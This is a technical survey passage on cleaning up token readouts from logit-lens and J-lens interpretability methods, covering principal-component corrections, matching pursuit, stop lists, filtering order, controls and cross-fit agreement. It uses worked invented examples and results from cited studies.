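A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, and search engines use it to find similar texts. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, decoded the embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts from eight embedding models and from the language models they were built on. For a sentence about the release of a video game, the original language models mostly returned words like "and" and "the". The embedding models returned words like "game", "November" and "Nintendo", although "Nintendo" wasn't in the text.

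Nie and colleagues measured how often at least one of the top ten tokens occurred in the text. Most of the original models did well too, but the measure also counts "and" and "the" as matches, and most texts contain them. Another of their measures avoids this problem by pooling all the texts and counting each matching token once. The embedding models scored higher on it, so their matches were more varied.

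To find the cause, they computed the main directions along which the original models' embeddings lie. The first of these, which they call the first principal component, contributed far more to the scores of meaningless tokens than to those of meaningful ones. It was also where the embedding models differed most from the originals. They then corrected the original embeddings with

$$h' = h+\lambda u_1$$

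where $u_1$ is the first direction and $\lambda$ is close to the average difference between the two models along it. In an example with GPT-Neo and a sentence about a crime film, this brought more meaningful words from the text into the top ten.

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every text, each token's score changes by the same amount in every text. The correction is therefore closer to subtracting an average than to removing a direction, and it needs a second, fine-tuned model to set $\lambda$. It also isn't universal, because the component shrank during fine-tuning in most of the pairs but grew slightly in one, GritLM. Nie and colleagues add that adjusting this component alone doesn't make the original embeddings as useful as the fine-tuned ones.

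Wu and colleagues (2026) take their directions from the unembedding matrix and remove both ends of the spectrum, keeping only the middle channels:

$$h' = V_{\text{mid}}V_{\text{mid}}^{\top}h$$

They decoded the same paragraph about the logit lens with three models before and after filtering. Filtering removed the function words from all three lists of top tokens, but some of the replacements were junk. Mistral's top six tokens were a comma, "the", "in", "a", a bracket and "and" before filtering, and "hidden" (twice), "Hidden", "activation", "lens" and "activ" after it. For Qwen, tokens such as "We", "The" and a line break were replaced by "Language", "Lens" and four others, including the fragments "eca" and "agination". Llama's new list contained "ambre" and "sole" as well as the two relevant words mentioned earlier.

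To see whether the filtered embeddings were more useful, Wu and colleagues tested them on 49 datasets for tasks such as search and clustering. The average score rose for every model they tried, by up to 14.1%. They also compared different filters on the Qwen model, each of which kept half of the dimensions:

| What the filter removes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.1 |
| Both ends | 54.6 |
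| Weakest half | 53.2 |
| Randomly chosen half of the vector's entries | 49.3 |
| Strongest half | 47.5 |
| Middle | 47.1 |

The gain therefore doesn't come simply from using fewer dimensions. Whitening, an older method that rescales embeddings using statistics from a set of sample texts, reached 53.0.

The poor result for removing the strongest half isn't evidence against removing four or eight directions, because that filter discarded 448 of them. But it suggests that strong channels also carry meaning, so $k$ should stay small. The task scores are only indirect evidence about readouts, because they measure whether similar texts have similar vectors. Removing what all texts share can raise those scores even if the decoded words get no better. The word lists are more direct evidence, but they come from a single paragraph and from pooled final-layer states.

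### Sparse decomposition in place of ranking

Sparse decomposition corrects a list by taking into account which tokens it already contains. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) gives the steps of one version, matching pursuit. The algorithm starts with the whole hidden state as the remainder, $\rho_0=h$, and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the token whose direction has the largest inner product with the remainder: $v_k = \arg\max_v\, d_v\cdot\rho_{k-1}$.
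2. Refit the weights of all tokens chosen so far, with none below zero, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to $h$.
3. Subtract this sum from $h$ to get the new remainder, $\rho_k$.

It stops after a set number of tokens (10 or 16 in the paper), or when no token has a positive inner product with the remainder.

In an invented example with two numbers per state, the directions are (1, 0) for "the", (0.9, 0) for "and", and (0, 1) for "volcano". The state (5, 3) gives them scores of 5, 4.5, and 3, so "volcano" ranks last. Matching pursuit first chooses "the" with a weight of 5, which leaves a remainder of (0, 3). "Volcano" still scores 3 on this remainder, but "and" scores 0, so matching pursuit chooses "volcano" second and never chooses "and".

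The method assumes that generic tokens have similar directions, so one can stand in for the others. This is plausible for the J-lens, whose token directions all mix the same channels. Ostrow and colleagues describe the decomposition as selecting a few of these mixtures, so "the" may appear in the list as a label for a channel that many common words share.

But the decomposition still chooses "the" first. The first remainder is the hidden state itself, so the first token chosen is always the one at the top of the ordinary ranking. (If the software first scales all directions to the same length, it is the token with the highest cosine similarity.) Subtracting an average beforehand solves this. In the example, subtracting (5, 0) leaves (0, 3), and "volcano" is the only token chosen. Gurnee and colleagues combine the two methods to study how Claude represents a concept. They record the hidden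 state after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, subtract the average for 100 other concepts, and decompose the rest into 16 tokens. These tokens typically account for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

Noise can also remain after the decomposition. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, the top tokens mixed tokenizer noise with words about grammar, such as "sentence", "noun", "Passive" and "pronoun" on Gemma-3-27B-IT, and "verb" and "ambiguous" on Qwen3.6-27B. The grammatical words may well be accurate, since the paper studies how models represent the roles of words in a sentence. The noise shows that a token can help rebuild a hidden state without describing it sensibly.

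### Filtering the Jacobians behind a J-lens

The last correction changes the lens instead of its scores. A J-lens averages the Jacobians for many pairs of positions, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* finds that a small share of these pairs accounts for most of the total effect. It measures the strength of each pair by its energy $E$, which is the sum of the squared entries of its Jacobian $K$:

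$$E = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2$$

The filter keeps only the pairs with the highest energy and averages those. It assumes that the weaker pairs mostly add noise.

The paper tested this on Qwen3-8B with lenses fitted to 200 texts, using six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. For each prompt, it counted the combinations of layer and position where a concept was among the top ten tokens. The table shows the average count over all six sets and the results for two of them:

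| Pairs kept | Average | Multilingual prompts | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 40.1 | 16.6 |
| Top 50% | 18.6 | 38.5 | 15.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 | 48.4 | 16.4 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 | 47.4 | 15.8 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 31.6 | 13.3 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the average by 18%, but about two fifths of the total gain came from the multilingual prompts. Multi-step reasoning didn't improve. Keeping only 1% was worse than not filtering. The best fraction may differ for other models, and the paper describes itself as work in progress.

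The paper doesn't report how many generic tokens the lists contained. When a concept enters the top ten, it pushes out another token, but that token could be "the" or another content word. Filtering also made the lens slightly better at predicting the actual next token in the last layers. Function words are often the correct prediction, so filtering may have added some to those layers' lists. Measuring how often common tokens recur across unrelated prompts, before and after filtering, would show whether filtering reduced them.

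## Filtering with a common-word list

A stop list, unlike a score correction, removes a listed word whatever its score. It takes one line of code, and anyone can see what it does. But stop lists come from library search, where deleting a common word does little harm, and that may not be true when reading a model.

### Where stop lists come from

In the 1950s, Hans Peter Luhn of IBM worked on machines that could find documents on a given topic, work he described in *A Statistical Approach to Mechanized Encoding and Searching of Literary Information*. As Dickinson recounts in *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), Luhn proposed that words of middling frequency are the most useful for telling documents apart. "The" occurs in every document and a very rare word occurs in almost none, so neither helps much in a search. Luhn also used word frequency to summarize articles. *The Automatic Creation of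 Literature Abstracts* (1958) describes a program that scored an article's words, then its sentences, and printed the highest-scoring sentences as an abstract.

Salton's retrieval system SMART listed common words in what its developers called a negative dictionary. Cornell University's *Automatic Dictionary Construction* (1970), a report from that project, found that removing these words significantly raised precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Another reason to remove them was that it made the index 30% to 50% smaller.

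Fox's *A stop list for general text* (1989) describes how he built one influential list. He started with the 278 words that occur more than 300 times in the Brown corpus, which contains about a million words of American English. He removed 32 that seemed too important for searching and added 26 that might be very frequent in certain kinds of literature. He then added 149 more because his software could filter them with almost no extra computation, which brought the total to 421.

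Search engines have since largely given up the practice. According to Dickinson, better compression and word weighting eliminated the savings, and developers went from lists of 200 to 300 words to very short lists and then to none.

In a search, the presence of "but" in a document matters only if it helps to choose between documents, while in a readout it is the result that needs explaining. Fox could add 149 words with no downside, but each word added to a list for readouts could hide a finding from the researcher. A stop list also covers only the upper end of Luhn's band, so it doesn't remove rare fragments like "vah" and "valea", which are the bigger problem in the early layers of a logit lens.

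### Which words to list

Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists that range from 24 to 988 words. Together the lists contain 2,066 different words, of which 64 appear on more than 80% of the lists and 807 appear on only one.

Some of the word choices in these lists are hard to defend. The list in scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, contained "very" but not "really" and "has" but not "does". It also contained "system" and, until 2011, "computer", either of which could be the most informative word in a readout from a text about programming. The library's maintainers didn't know how the list had been compiled.

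A frequency cut-off avoids some of this. *Dropping common terms*, a textbook page on search, describes the usual first step in making a stop list, which is to sort all words by how often they occur. A researcher can then remove every word above a certain rank, and has only that rank to report and justify. But the cut-off also removes common content words, such as "time" or "people", and misses rare function words like "whom".

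Discourse markers need separate treatment because standard lists cover them unevenly. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts the tokens of model-written answers into categories, using 80 one-word connectives from the DiMLex-Eng lexicon, including "thus", "therefore" and "if". A second list of 16 "reflection markers", which includes "However", takes precedence over the first. With separate lists, a researcher can remove articles and prepositions but keep connectives, which makes sense because connectives can themselves be evidence, as "BUT" was for Claude.

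### Matching tokens to words

A stop list of words is hard to match against a readout of tokens because one word can appear as several different tokens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) faces this problem when it searches J-lens readouts for a concept. Its largest minimal set for "evaluation" has three entries: the word with a space in front, the word without one, and the capitalized word with a space in front. A stop list that contains only the bare form of "the" would miss the form with a space in front, which is the usual one in running text.

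*Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* solves this by ignoring case and surrounding spaces and punctuation. That works for most words, but ignoring case also merges "US" with "us" and "May" with "may", and would have deleted "BUT" as well.

Contractions cause more trouble because programs split them differently. Nothman and colleagues found that some split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", but only one of the 52 lists contains "n't". Others produce "doesn", which their own lists lack. Nothman and colleagues suggest running the software's tokenizer over the stop list. For a language model, this means tokenizing each listed word in its common forms and keeping only the forms that are single tokens. Pieces of split words shouldn't go on the list because they can be words themselves. If a tokenizer splits "oneself" into "ones" and "elf", listing both pieces would remove "elf" from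 the readout even when the text is about elves.

Matching parts of words is riskier still. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) counts a decoded token as a hit if it contains any of a set of words related to the behavior under study. This is reasonable for "German", since it also finds "Germany". With a stop list, the same rule would remove "history" because it contains "or", along with every token containing "a", which is most of the vocabulary.

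Even an exact match can be wrong, because a token that looks like a function word may be the start of a longer word. For example, "in" could be the start of "injunction".

### Which languages to cover

Models trained on several languages often return words from more than one of them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* added Chinese, Japanese and German translations to its word sets because these languages were predominant among the top 100 tokens.

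An English-only stop list can distort a multilingual readout. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to a steering vector that makes models better at noticing errors. In the two models it examined, high-ranking tokens included "Nope" or "Wait" and several Chinese words for "but" and "but actually". An English-only list would delete any English "but" among them and keep the Chinese words, making it look as if the model represents contrast only in Chinese.

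Adding more languages can create the opposite problem of removing English content words, because different languages share spellings. "Die" is a German article, "son" is French for "his" or "her", and "car" is a French conjunction. A combined list would remove all three from English readouts. It is safer to choose languages by looking at readouts from a separate set of texts, and to check which English content words the combined list would delete.

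### Filtering before or after cutting the list

In an invented example, a researcher decodes a hidden state from a text about volcanoes and gets these top 20 words, in order: "the", "and", "volcano", "of", "a", "lava", "but", "in", "eruption", "to", "ash", "is", "that", "include", "for", "crater", "it", "items", "magma", "with". Twelve of these are on the stop list.

If the researcher takes the top 20 first and filters afterwards, eight words remain: "volcano", "lava", "eruption", "ash", "include", "crater", "items" and "magma". If the researcher filters the whole vocabulary first and then takes the top 20, twelve more words come up from lower ranks. In this example, five of the next 17 tokens are also on the list, so the search has to go down to rank 37:

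| | Filter after taking the top 20 | Filter before taking the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Words shown | 8 | 20 |
| Listed words removed | 12 | 17 |
| Depth reached | 20 | 37 |

In general, a list of $k$ words filtered with stop list $S$ reaches the depth

$$D = \min\{d : |\text{top}_d(h)\setminus S| = k\}$$

where $\text{top}_d(h)$ contains the $d$ highest-scoring tokens for hidden state $h$. The number of removed words is $D-k$.

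The refilled words may be noise, even though they look just like the others. Suppose the model has 50,000 tokens, and their scores for this state have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. "Magma", at rank 19, scores 7.0, which is four standard deviations above the average. The last refilled word, "wallet", at rank 37, scores 5.8, which is 3.2 standard deviations above. If the scores were independent random draws from a normal distribution, about two tokens would score as high as "magma" and about 34 as high as "wallet". The score of "wallet" is therefore roughly what chance alone would produce at its rank. Real scores are neither independent nor exactly normal, so a better comparison is the score at the same rank in readouts from random vectors.

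Filtering afterwards is more cautious because it never shows a word that wasn't in the original top 20, but it sometimes leaves almost nothing. In the raw top-six lists that Wu and colleagues print for three models, it would leave a comma and a quotation mark for Llama, a comma and a bracket for Mistral, and the letter "G", a quotation mark and a line break for Qwen. The researcher then has to look further down the list, correct the scores, or accept that the readout has no usable content words near the top.

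The order matters even more for sparse decomposition. In the earlier invented example, matching pursuit decomposed the state (5, 3) into "the" and "volcano", so deleting "the" afterwards leaves "volcano". Adding a token "items" with the direction (0.8, 0.1) doesn't change this. But if the stop list removes "the" and "and" before the decomposition, "items" is chosen first, because it scores 4.3 against 3 for "volcano". The decomposition then explains the part of the state that "the" would have explained with the best remaining candidate, which is the most generic word not on the list. It is therefore better to decompose with every token and remove listed words from the result.

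Researchers have debated the same question for topic models, statistical models that sort the words of a document collection into themes. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) reports that Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017) found better topics after removing very frequent words and proposed removing them after fitting the model instead of before. *Analysing the Impact of Removing Infrequent Words on Topic Quality* (2023) summarizes the same study as finding that removal before fitting doesn't affect the inferred topics. The two accounts are compatible if deleting common words mostly makes the printed lists easier to read, since that works just as well after fitting.

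Whichever order a researcher chooses, a published readout should include the raw list, the number of words removed and the depth reached. For the example, "20 words shown, 17 removed, depth 37" is enough to report the numbers. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether filtering changed hardly any of the list or replaced most of it. The readout should also name the stop list and state the matching rule, since both affect how many words are removed.

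### How researchers have used such lists

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses a stop list to redirect labels instead of deleting words. An attribution graph shows which features inside a model contributed to a particular output. A graph can contain thousands of features, so Birardi and Paulo label them automatically by running each one on several short prompts and recording the token where it is most active.

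Many features are most active on a function word. One feature in Gemma-2-2B peaked on "is" in the original prompt, which made it look like a detector for "is". Across the other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", and the next word was always "capital". The feature apparently helps the model say "capital". To find such labels, the method checks each peak against a fixed list of 87 English function words. If the word is listed, the method looks for the nearest content word up to seven tokens away. It searches forward from articles and most prepositions, backward from "of", and in both directions from conjunctions.

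Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by suppressing the features labeled with one US state, city or capital and amplifying those labeled with another. With the best combination of labels for each pair, the model switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features. This supports the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the word list contributes, because they report no comparison with another list or with none. The choice of words is also debatable, since the list includes "but", "yet" and "must" but omits "not", so the method treats a negation as a content word.

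The procedure failed on a French prompt about the opposite of "petit". Features peaked on French words such as "de" and "est", which the list didn't contain, or on the English contraction "'s", so the rule for function words either never applied or applied in the wrong direction. Birardi and Paulo restored reliable labels by adding a small French list and excluding more tokens that occur in both languages. The failure was easy to spot because the labels became incoherent. In an ordinary readout, omitting a language from the list would only leave a few foreign function words that look like content words to anyone who can't read them.

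Stop lists also help to select words for an intervention. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, steer models away from behaviors such as toxic language. They need a set of words typical of the behavior, so they compare each word's probability in texts with the behavior, $p_S(w)$, and in texts without it, $p_D(w)$:

$$KL_w = p_S(w)\log\frac{p_S(w)}{p_D(w)}$$

The factor $p_S(w)$ favors common words. In an invented example, "the" makes up 5.5% of the toxic texts and 5% of the others, which gives it a score of 0.0052. "Idiot" is ten times as common in the toxic texts, at 0.1% against 0.01%, but scores only 0.0023. Tallini and colleagues therefore remove stop words, then keep the 70 highest-scoring words in each direction. They also drop words with non-ASCII characters, which removes anything in Chinese and any English words with accents.

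Some generic words got through the filter. In about a third of the toxicity experiments, Tallini and colleagues also removed overly generic terms by hand, but they don't say how they chose them. In an experiment on film reviews, they decomposed the output of individual attention heads into words from the filtered set. One head gave "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", while another gave "always", "even", "really", "many" and "today". The second list could reflect how reviewers express enthusiasm, or its words could be substitutes for the function words that the filter had removed, as "items" was above. Steering beat a standard method in eight of nine comparisons, but none of the experiments tested it without the stop list.

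In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) replaced each word in novels and scientific texts with a vector representing its meaning, then computed the main directions along which these vectors vary. Without filtering, the first direction mostly separated common function words from rare words. They then removed the 100 most common words of each text, along with words that occurred fewer than five times, which made topics more visible. In *War and Peace*, the second direction had "regiment" and "infantry" at one end and "really" and "yourself" at the other.

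Removing the 100 most common words still didn't make the first direction about topics. The next most common words took their place, and one end of the direction now held "any", "than", "its" and "us", along with "government" and "people". With a longer list, slightly less common words would probably replace those in turn, and the filter would delete more content words. Filtering therefore can't fully remove a frequency effect that is part of the vectors themselves.

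A topic model can separate stop words from other words instead of deleting them. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (Dieng, 2020) describes a model that represents words and topics as vectors in the same space. When Dieng left the stop words in a collection of *New York Times* articles, the model put them in a topic of their own without using a predefined list. A readout has no such mechanism, but a researcher can imitate the result by printing generic tokens in a second column with their original ranks. The volcano readout would then show eight content words on the left and twelve listed words on the right, including "but" at rank 7.

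### Objections to filtering

The most serious objection is that the filter itself makes the list look topical. Finding only content words in a layer's filtered readouts doesn't show that the layer represents subject matter and not grammar, because the filter removes the function words. Most random tokens would also pass the filter, since few tokens in a vocabulary are function words, and people easily find a theme in a short list of unrelated nouns.

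The best reply is to apply the same filter to a control. A researcher could filter the readouts for ten texts, shuffle them, and ask someone who hasn't seen the pairing to match each list to its text. Guessing would get one in ten right on average, so if the person does much better, the remaining words carry information about the texts. The researcher could also filter readouts from random vectors. If readers find convincing themes in those too, finding a theme is weak evidence that a readout is meaningful.

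A control with a known answer is also useful. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* decoded a vector from neutral text and found none of the expected words for one hidden behavior, which involved poison and fish. It then decoded a second vector that had to contain information about that task and found ten such words in the top 100. This showed that the lens could find these words, so their absence from the first vector was evidence about that vector.

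But a filter can affect the control differently from the original. Degli Esposti and Montemurro compared their texts with artificial versions that had the same words in a different order and were designed to match a long-range pattern in the originals. When they applied the same filter to both, the pattern weakened more in the artificial version for 22 of 28 texts, so the two no longer matched. They therefore built another control that matched the originals after filtering. The equivalent check for readouts is to count how many words the filter removes from each list. If it removes twelve from the original and two from the control, the comparison is unfair because the words that refill the two lists come from different depths in their rankings.

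A second objection is that stop lists delete words that change the meaning of other words. If a readout contains "not" and "safe", most stop lists leave only "safe". They usually delete "must" and "may" too, which removes the difference between an obligation and a permission. Dickinson points out that in legal texts, removing "and" and "or" makes the US Constitution's Privileges and Immunities Clause indistinguishable from its Privileges or Immunities Clause. Riloff found in *Little Words Can Make a Big Difference for Text Classification* that features using local context, including negation, prepositions and verb forms, classified texts better than simple index terms in two subject areas.

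The loss is also inconsistent. Nothman and colleagues found lists that include "has", "hasnt", "have" and "had" but leave out "havent" and "hadnt", so whether the filter removes a negation can depend on the verb's tense. Printing the raw list next to the filtered one solves most of this, if people read it. It also helps to keep negations, modal verbs and contrast words off the common-word list.

The third objection is that the researcher has many filters to choose from. Combining 52 lists with two ways of handling case and two filter orders already gives 208 versions of every readout, and one of them will probably look better than the rest. Luhn warned in 1957 that editing documents too much before a search increases the likelihood of bias from current interests and points of view. He preferred to leave the material as complete as possible and interpret it at the end.

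Tuning a stop list to a specific task can bring almost no benefit. Dickinson trained simple classifiers to predict from US Supreme Court opinions whether the decision was liberal or conservative and whether it rested on constitutional law. Dickinson tested three common stop lists on both tasks, with two settings each, and accuracy fell slightly in all twelve tests. Dickinson then removed about 18,500 candidate words one at a time and combined those whose removal seemed to help into a custom list for each task. On opinions not used to build the lists, the gains were 0.0023 and 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

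Filtering may still be useful for readouts despite these results, because a classifier can learn to ignore "the", but a person reading 20 words loses the places it takes up. The results do show that a list can look helpful on the data used to build it and then do nothing on new data, so the researcher should choose the list, the matching rule and the depth before looking at the readouts of interest. If a word like "include" turns out to be a nuisance, the researcher can add it and then test the new list on prompts that weren't used to make that decision.

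## Keeping only words that recur across repeated fits

A stop list can't separate "volcano" from "wallet", the word at rank 37 in the earlier example, because both are uncommon nouns. A researcher can sometimes separate them by fitting a tuned lens or J-lens again on other texts, decoding the same hidden state and keeping only the words that recur. If an error in the first fit put "wallet" in the list, a second fit will probably drop it. But if the hidden state itself happens to point slightly towards "wallet", every accurate fit will list the word again, because the hidden state doesn't change between fits.

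### What can change between fits

Refits can differ in the language of the texts and the type of lens, as well as in the texts themselves, the sample size and the random seed. Drawing new texts from the same collection shows how much the list depends on the sample, but it can't reveal errors that all such samples share. If the whole collection is in English, every refit will repeat the errors that come from fitting the lens to English.

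Refitting with a new seed can be an even weaker test. The standard J-lens procedure computes its Jacobians exactly, so the same texts give the same matrix apart from rounding. The seed matters only if it selects the texts, or if the software estimates the Jacobians from random probes to save time.

Settings that stay fixed across refits can also be wrong. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass a text through the same layers several times. Its first lenses measured effects on the state after the last pass, as one would in an ordinary model, and failed as readouts on both looped models. Choosing a different target state solved the problem, which refitting the original lenses on new texts would not have done.

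Some recent studies rely on a single fit. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits one J-lens for Qwen3-8B to 24 short texts, then counts how many of the top ten tokens are words for falsity, such as "untrue" or "bogus". *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fits a J-lens for the base version of Olmo 3 7B to 616 texts and reuses that lens for three later versions of the model. Differences between versions therefore can't come from refitting, but the lens may suit the later versions less well.

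### Measuring agreement between lists

The simplest measure is top-1 disagreement, the share of prompts for which two fits rank different tokens first. It is easy to interpret but sensitive to near-ties. If "volcano" and "lava" have almost the same score, a tiny change in the lens swaps their order, and the swap counts as a full disagreement.

Comparing the top $k$ tokens avoids this. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists that two fits return for the same hidden state, then

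$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard similarity} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, so it is lower than the overlap unless the lists match completely or share nothing. Two lists of ten that share five tokens have an overlap of 0.5 and a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. Neither measure accounts for token order.

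With more than two fits, a researcher can set a rule for individual words. Let $R_j$ be the list from fit $j$. The rule keeps token $v$ if it appears in at least $m$ of the $n$ lists:

$$\#\{j : v\in R_j\} \ge m$$

For example, the rule might require a word to appear in four of five fits. The fitting sets should be disjoint, because two lenses that share half their texts will agree partly because of the overlap. The value of $m$, like the stop list, has to be chosen in advance.

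### Changing the language of the fitting texts

He and colleagues tested how much the fitting texts matter while holding the hidden states fixed. They fitted J-lenses on 100 English or 100 Chinese web texts and decoded the last position of the same 80 prompts at four layers. For Ministral-3-8B, they used two disjoint sets of texts per language, so they could compare the effect of changing the language with that of refitting on different texts in the same language. For Qwen3.5-9B, they fitted one lens per language, then repeated the comparison with 300 texts. They also compared English with German on 90 prompts, leaving out words that look alike in the two languages.

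They also tested a second type of lens on Qwen. This ridge lens is related to the tuned lens and uses a linear map fitted by ridge regression, which discourages large entries. The table shows how often the top tokens differed at layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 for Ministral, and at layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 for Qwen.

| Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
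| Ministral, two English fits | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, two Chinese fits | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66–70% | 64–65% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese, 300 texts | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen, English and German, 300 texts | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |
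| Qwen, English and Chinese ridge lenses | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen, English J-lens and English ridge lens | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

The Ministral lens's readouts depend on the texts used to fit it, which He et al. call corpus conditionality. Refits on English texts alone give the same top token for at least 92% of prompts, but at the earliest layer, a lens fitted on Chinese texts gives a different top token for every prompt. Agreement among English refits could therefore overstate how reliable the readouts are.

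The Qwen results are slightly weaker evidence because they include no refits within a language, so some of the disagreement between English and Chinese could come from sampling variation. But that variation should shrink with more texts, and tripling the number of texts left the disagreement almost unchanged.

The two lenses may often give the same answer in different languages. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens returned "London" at layer 26 of Qwen, and the Chinese lens returned the Chinese word for London. The language of a readout is therefore poor evidence of the language a model "thinks" in. Gurnee et al. had decoded English words from a Chinese prompt and concluded that the intermediate computation happens in English. He et al. identified the most frequent script across layers for each of the 80 prompts. For 39 of them, it was Latin with the English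 lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens, although both lenses read identical states. This split was less common when the lenses were fitted on 300 texts.

Requiring a word to appear in both an English and a Chinese fit would remove correct answers such as "London" and favor tokens that both languages share. In He and colleagues' controls, digits and proper nouns with the same expected token in both languages showed no split. For the same reason, the rule could remove "the" but keep commas and line breaks. Treating translations as one word before counting avoids part of the problem. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* similarly counts 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsity and confusion together.

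Keeping only words that different types of lens agree on introduces another bias. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares how often the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens return the same top token on ordinary text. They almost never agree in the first third of the network and nearly always agree in the last few layers, where all three show the next token. This rule would therefore tend to discard intermediate concepts such as "Mars" and keep the model's next word, which is often a function word.

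### Different tokens with the same features

He and colleagues wanted to know whether two lenses that return different words still have something in common. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, splits each token's score into contributions from features that many tokens share. It first trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix. This rewrites the row $w_v$ of token $v$ as

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i a_{v,i}\,g_i + r_v$$

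Here $\mu$ is the average row, each $g_i$ is a feature direction, $a_{v,i}$ says how much of feature $i$ the row contains, and $r_v$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A row can use only a limited number of features, 128 for Qwen and 256 for Ministral in the main comparison of lenses. If $\tilde h$ is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the token's score is

$$w_v\cdot\tilde h = \mu\cdot\tilde h + \sum_i a_{v,i}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h) + r_v\cdot\tilde h$$

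Each term of the sum is one feature's contribution, and the dominant feature is the one whose contribution is largest in absolute value. The autoencoder is never given the texts used to fit the lenses, so the same features can describe the output of both.

In an invented example, the row for "London" contains 2 units of a feature for the city and 1 unit of a feature for Latin script. The row for its Chinese translation contains 2 units of the city feature and 1 unit of a feature for Chinese script. The English lens produces a vector whose inner products with the city, Latin and Chinese features are 3, 1 and 0, so "London" scores 6 + 1 = 7 and the Chinese word scores 6. With the Chinese lens, the inner products are 3, 0 and 1, so "London" scores 6 and the Chinese word scores 7. The top token changes, but the city feature contributes 6 of its 7 points with both lenses.

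The results follow this pattern in about half the cases. When the English and Chinese J-lenses returned different top tokens, the dominant feature was still the same 44% of the time on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral. The dominant features matched least often at the earliest layers. On Qwen, they matched for 26% of all prompts at layer 21 and 75% at layer 26, including prompts where the top tokens also matched.

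A shared dominant feature could also be generic. He and colleagues found a feature for frequent tokens in Ministral, which they show separately in some examples. The English and Chinese lenses agree on more than such generic features, though clearly less than two lenses fitted in the same language. If generic features explained most of the agreement, unrelated concepts would also have similar feature contributions, but the average cosine similarity was below 0.10 for different concepts from the same type of task. It was about 0.70 for the English and Chinese lenses on the same prompt, and 0.98–0.99 for refits of Ministral within one language. With the dominant features removed, the similarity between the English and Chinese lenses stayed above 0.50.

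Training the features involves random choices, so He and colleagues also tested whether the features recur. For Qwen3.5-2B, they trained three autoencoders with different seeds at each of two sizes. For a pair of words such as "bug" and "insect", they took the features that most favor one word over the other and collected the tokens most associated with those features. The third autoencoder recovered 75% of the tokens shared by the other two at the larger size, and 72% at the smaller. A simpler method based on neighboring rows recovered 43–49%, and groups for unrelated word pairs contained less than 2% of these shared tokens.

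The full groups overlapped much less, with average Jaccard similarities of 0.21 and 0.24. If the groups are about equally large, a token in one run's group has roughly a 35% to 39% chance of appearing in another run's group. A token that appears in two runs' groups has about twice that chance of appearing in the third. This is good evidence that recurrence can predict further recurrence, which an $m$-of-$n$ rule depends on. But these refits changed the autoencoder and not the lens, so the percentages don't apply to lens readouts.

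For single features, He and colleagues included a control for token frequency. They took the 12 tokens most associated with a feature and looked for them in another run, combining up to three of that run's features. The median share they recovered was 83% to 90%, compared with 25% for random groups of tokens with similar frequencies. Comparing readouts from different lens fits requires the same kind of control, because common tokens can recur even if they are unrelated to the text.

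### How many texts a stable lens needs

A J-lens is an average over texts, so its sampling error should fall with the square root of the number of texts $n$:

$$\hat J_n = J_{\text{corpus}} + \text{error}, \qquad \text{typical error} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

*Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis on the forum LessWrong, found this rate in practice. At about 100 texts, the error fell below a noise level estimated by comparing two halves of the data. The formula implies that a lens fitted on 24 texts has about twice the sampling error of one fitted on 100, and that going from 100 to 1,000 texts cuts the error to about a third. More texts from the same collection can't remove the difference between $J_{\text{corpus}}$ for English and for Chinese. This fits the Qwen results, where disagreement hardly changed between 100 and 300 texts.

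Other evidence suggests that about 100 texts are enough for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of texts from 1 to 1,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured how well the lens recovered known intermediate concepts. The gains beyond ten texts were modest. Leaving out positions where the next token contained no letters or digits brought no meaningful improvement, but their tests measured only the recovery of concepts, so this change might still reduce the punctuation in readouts.

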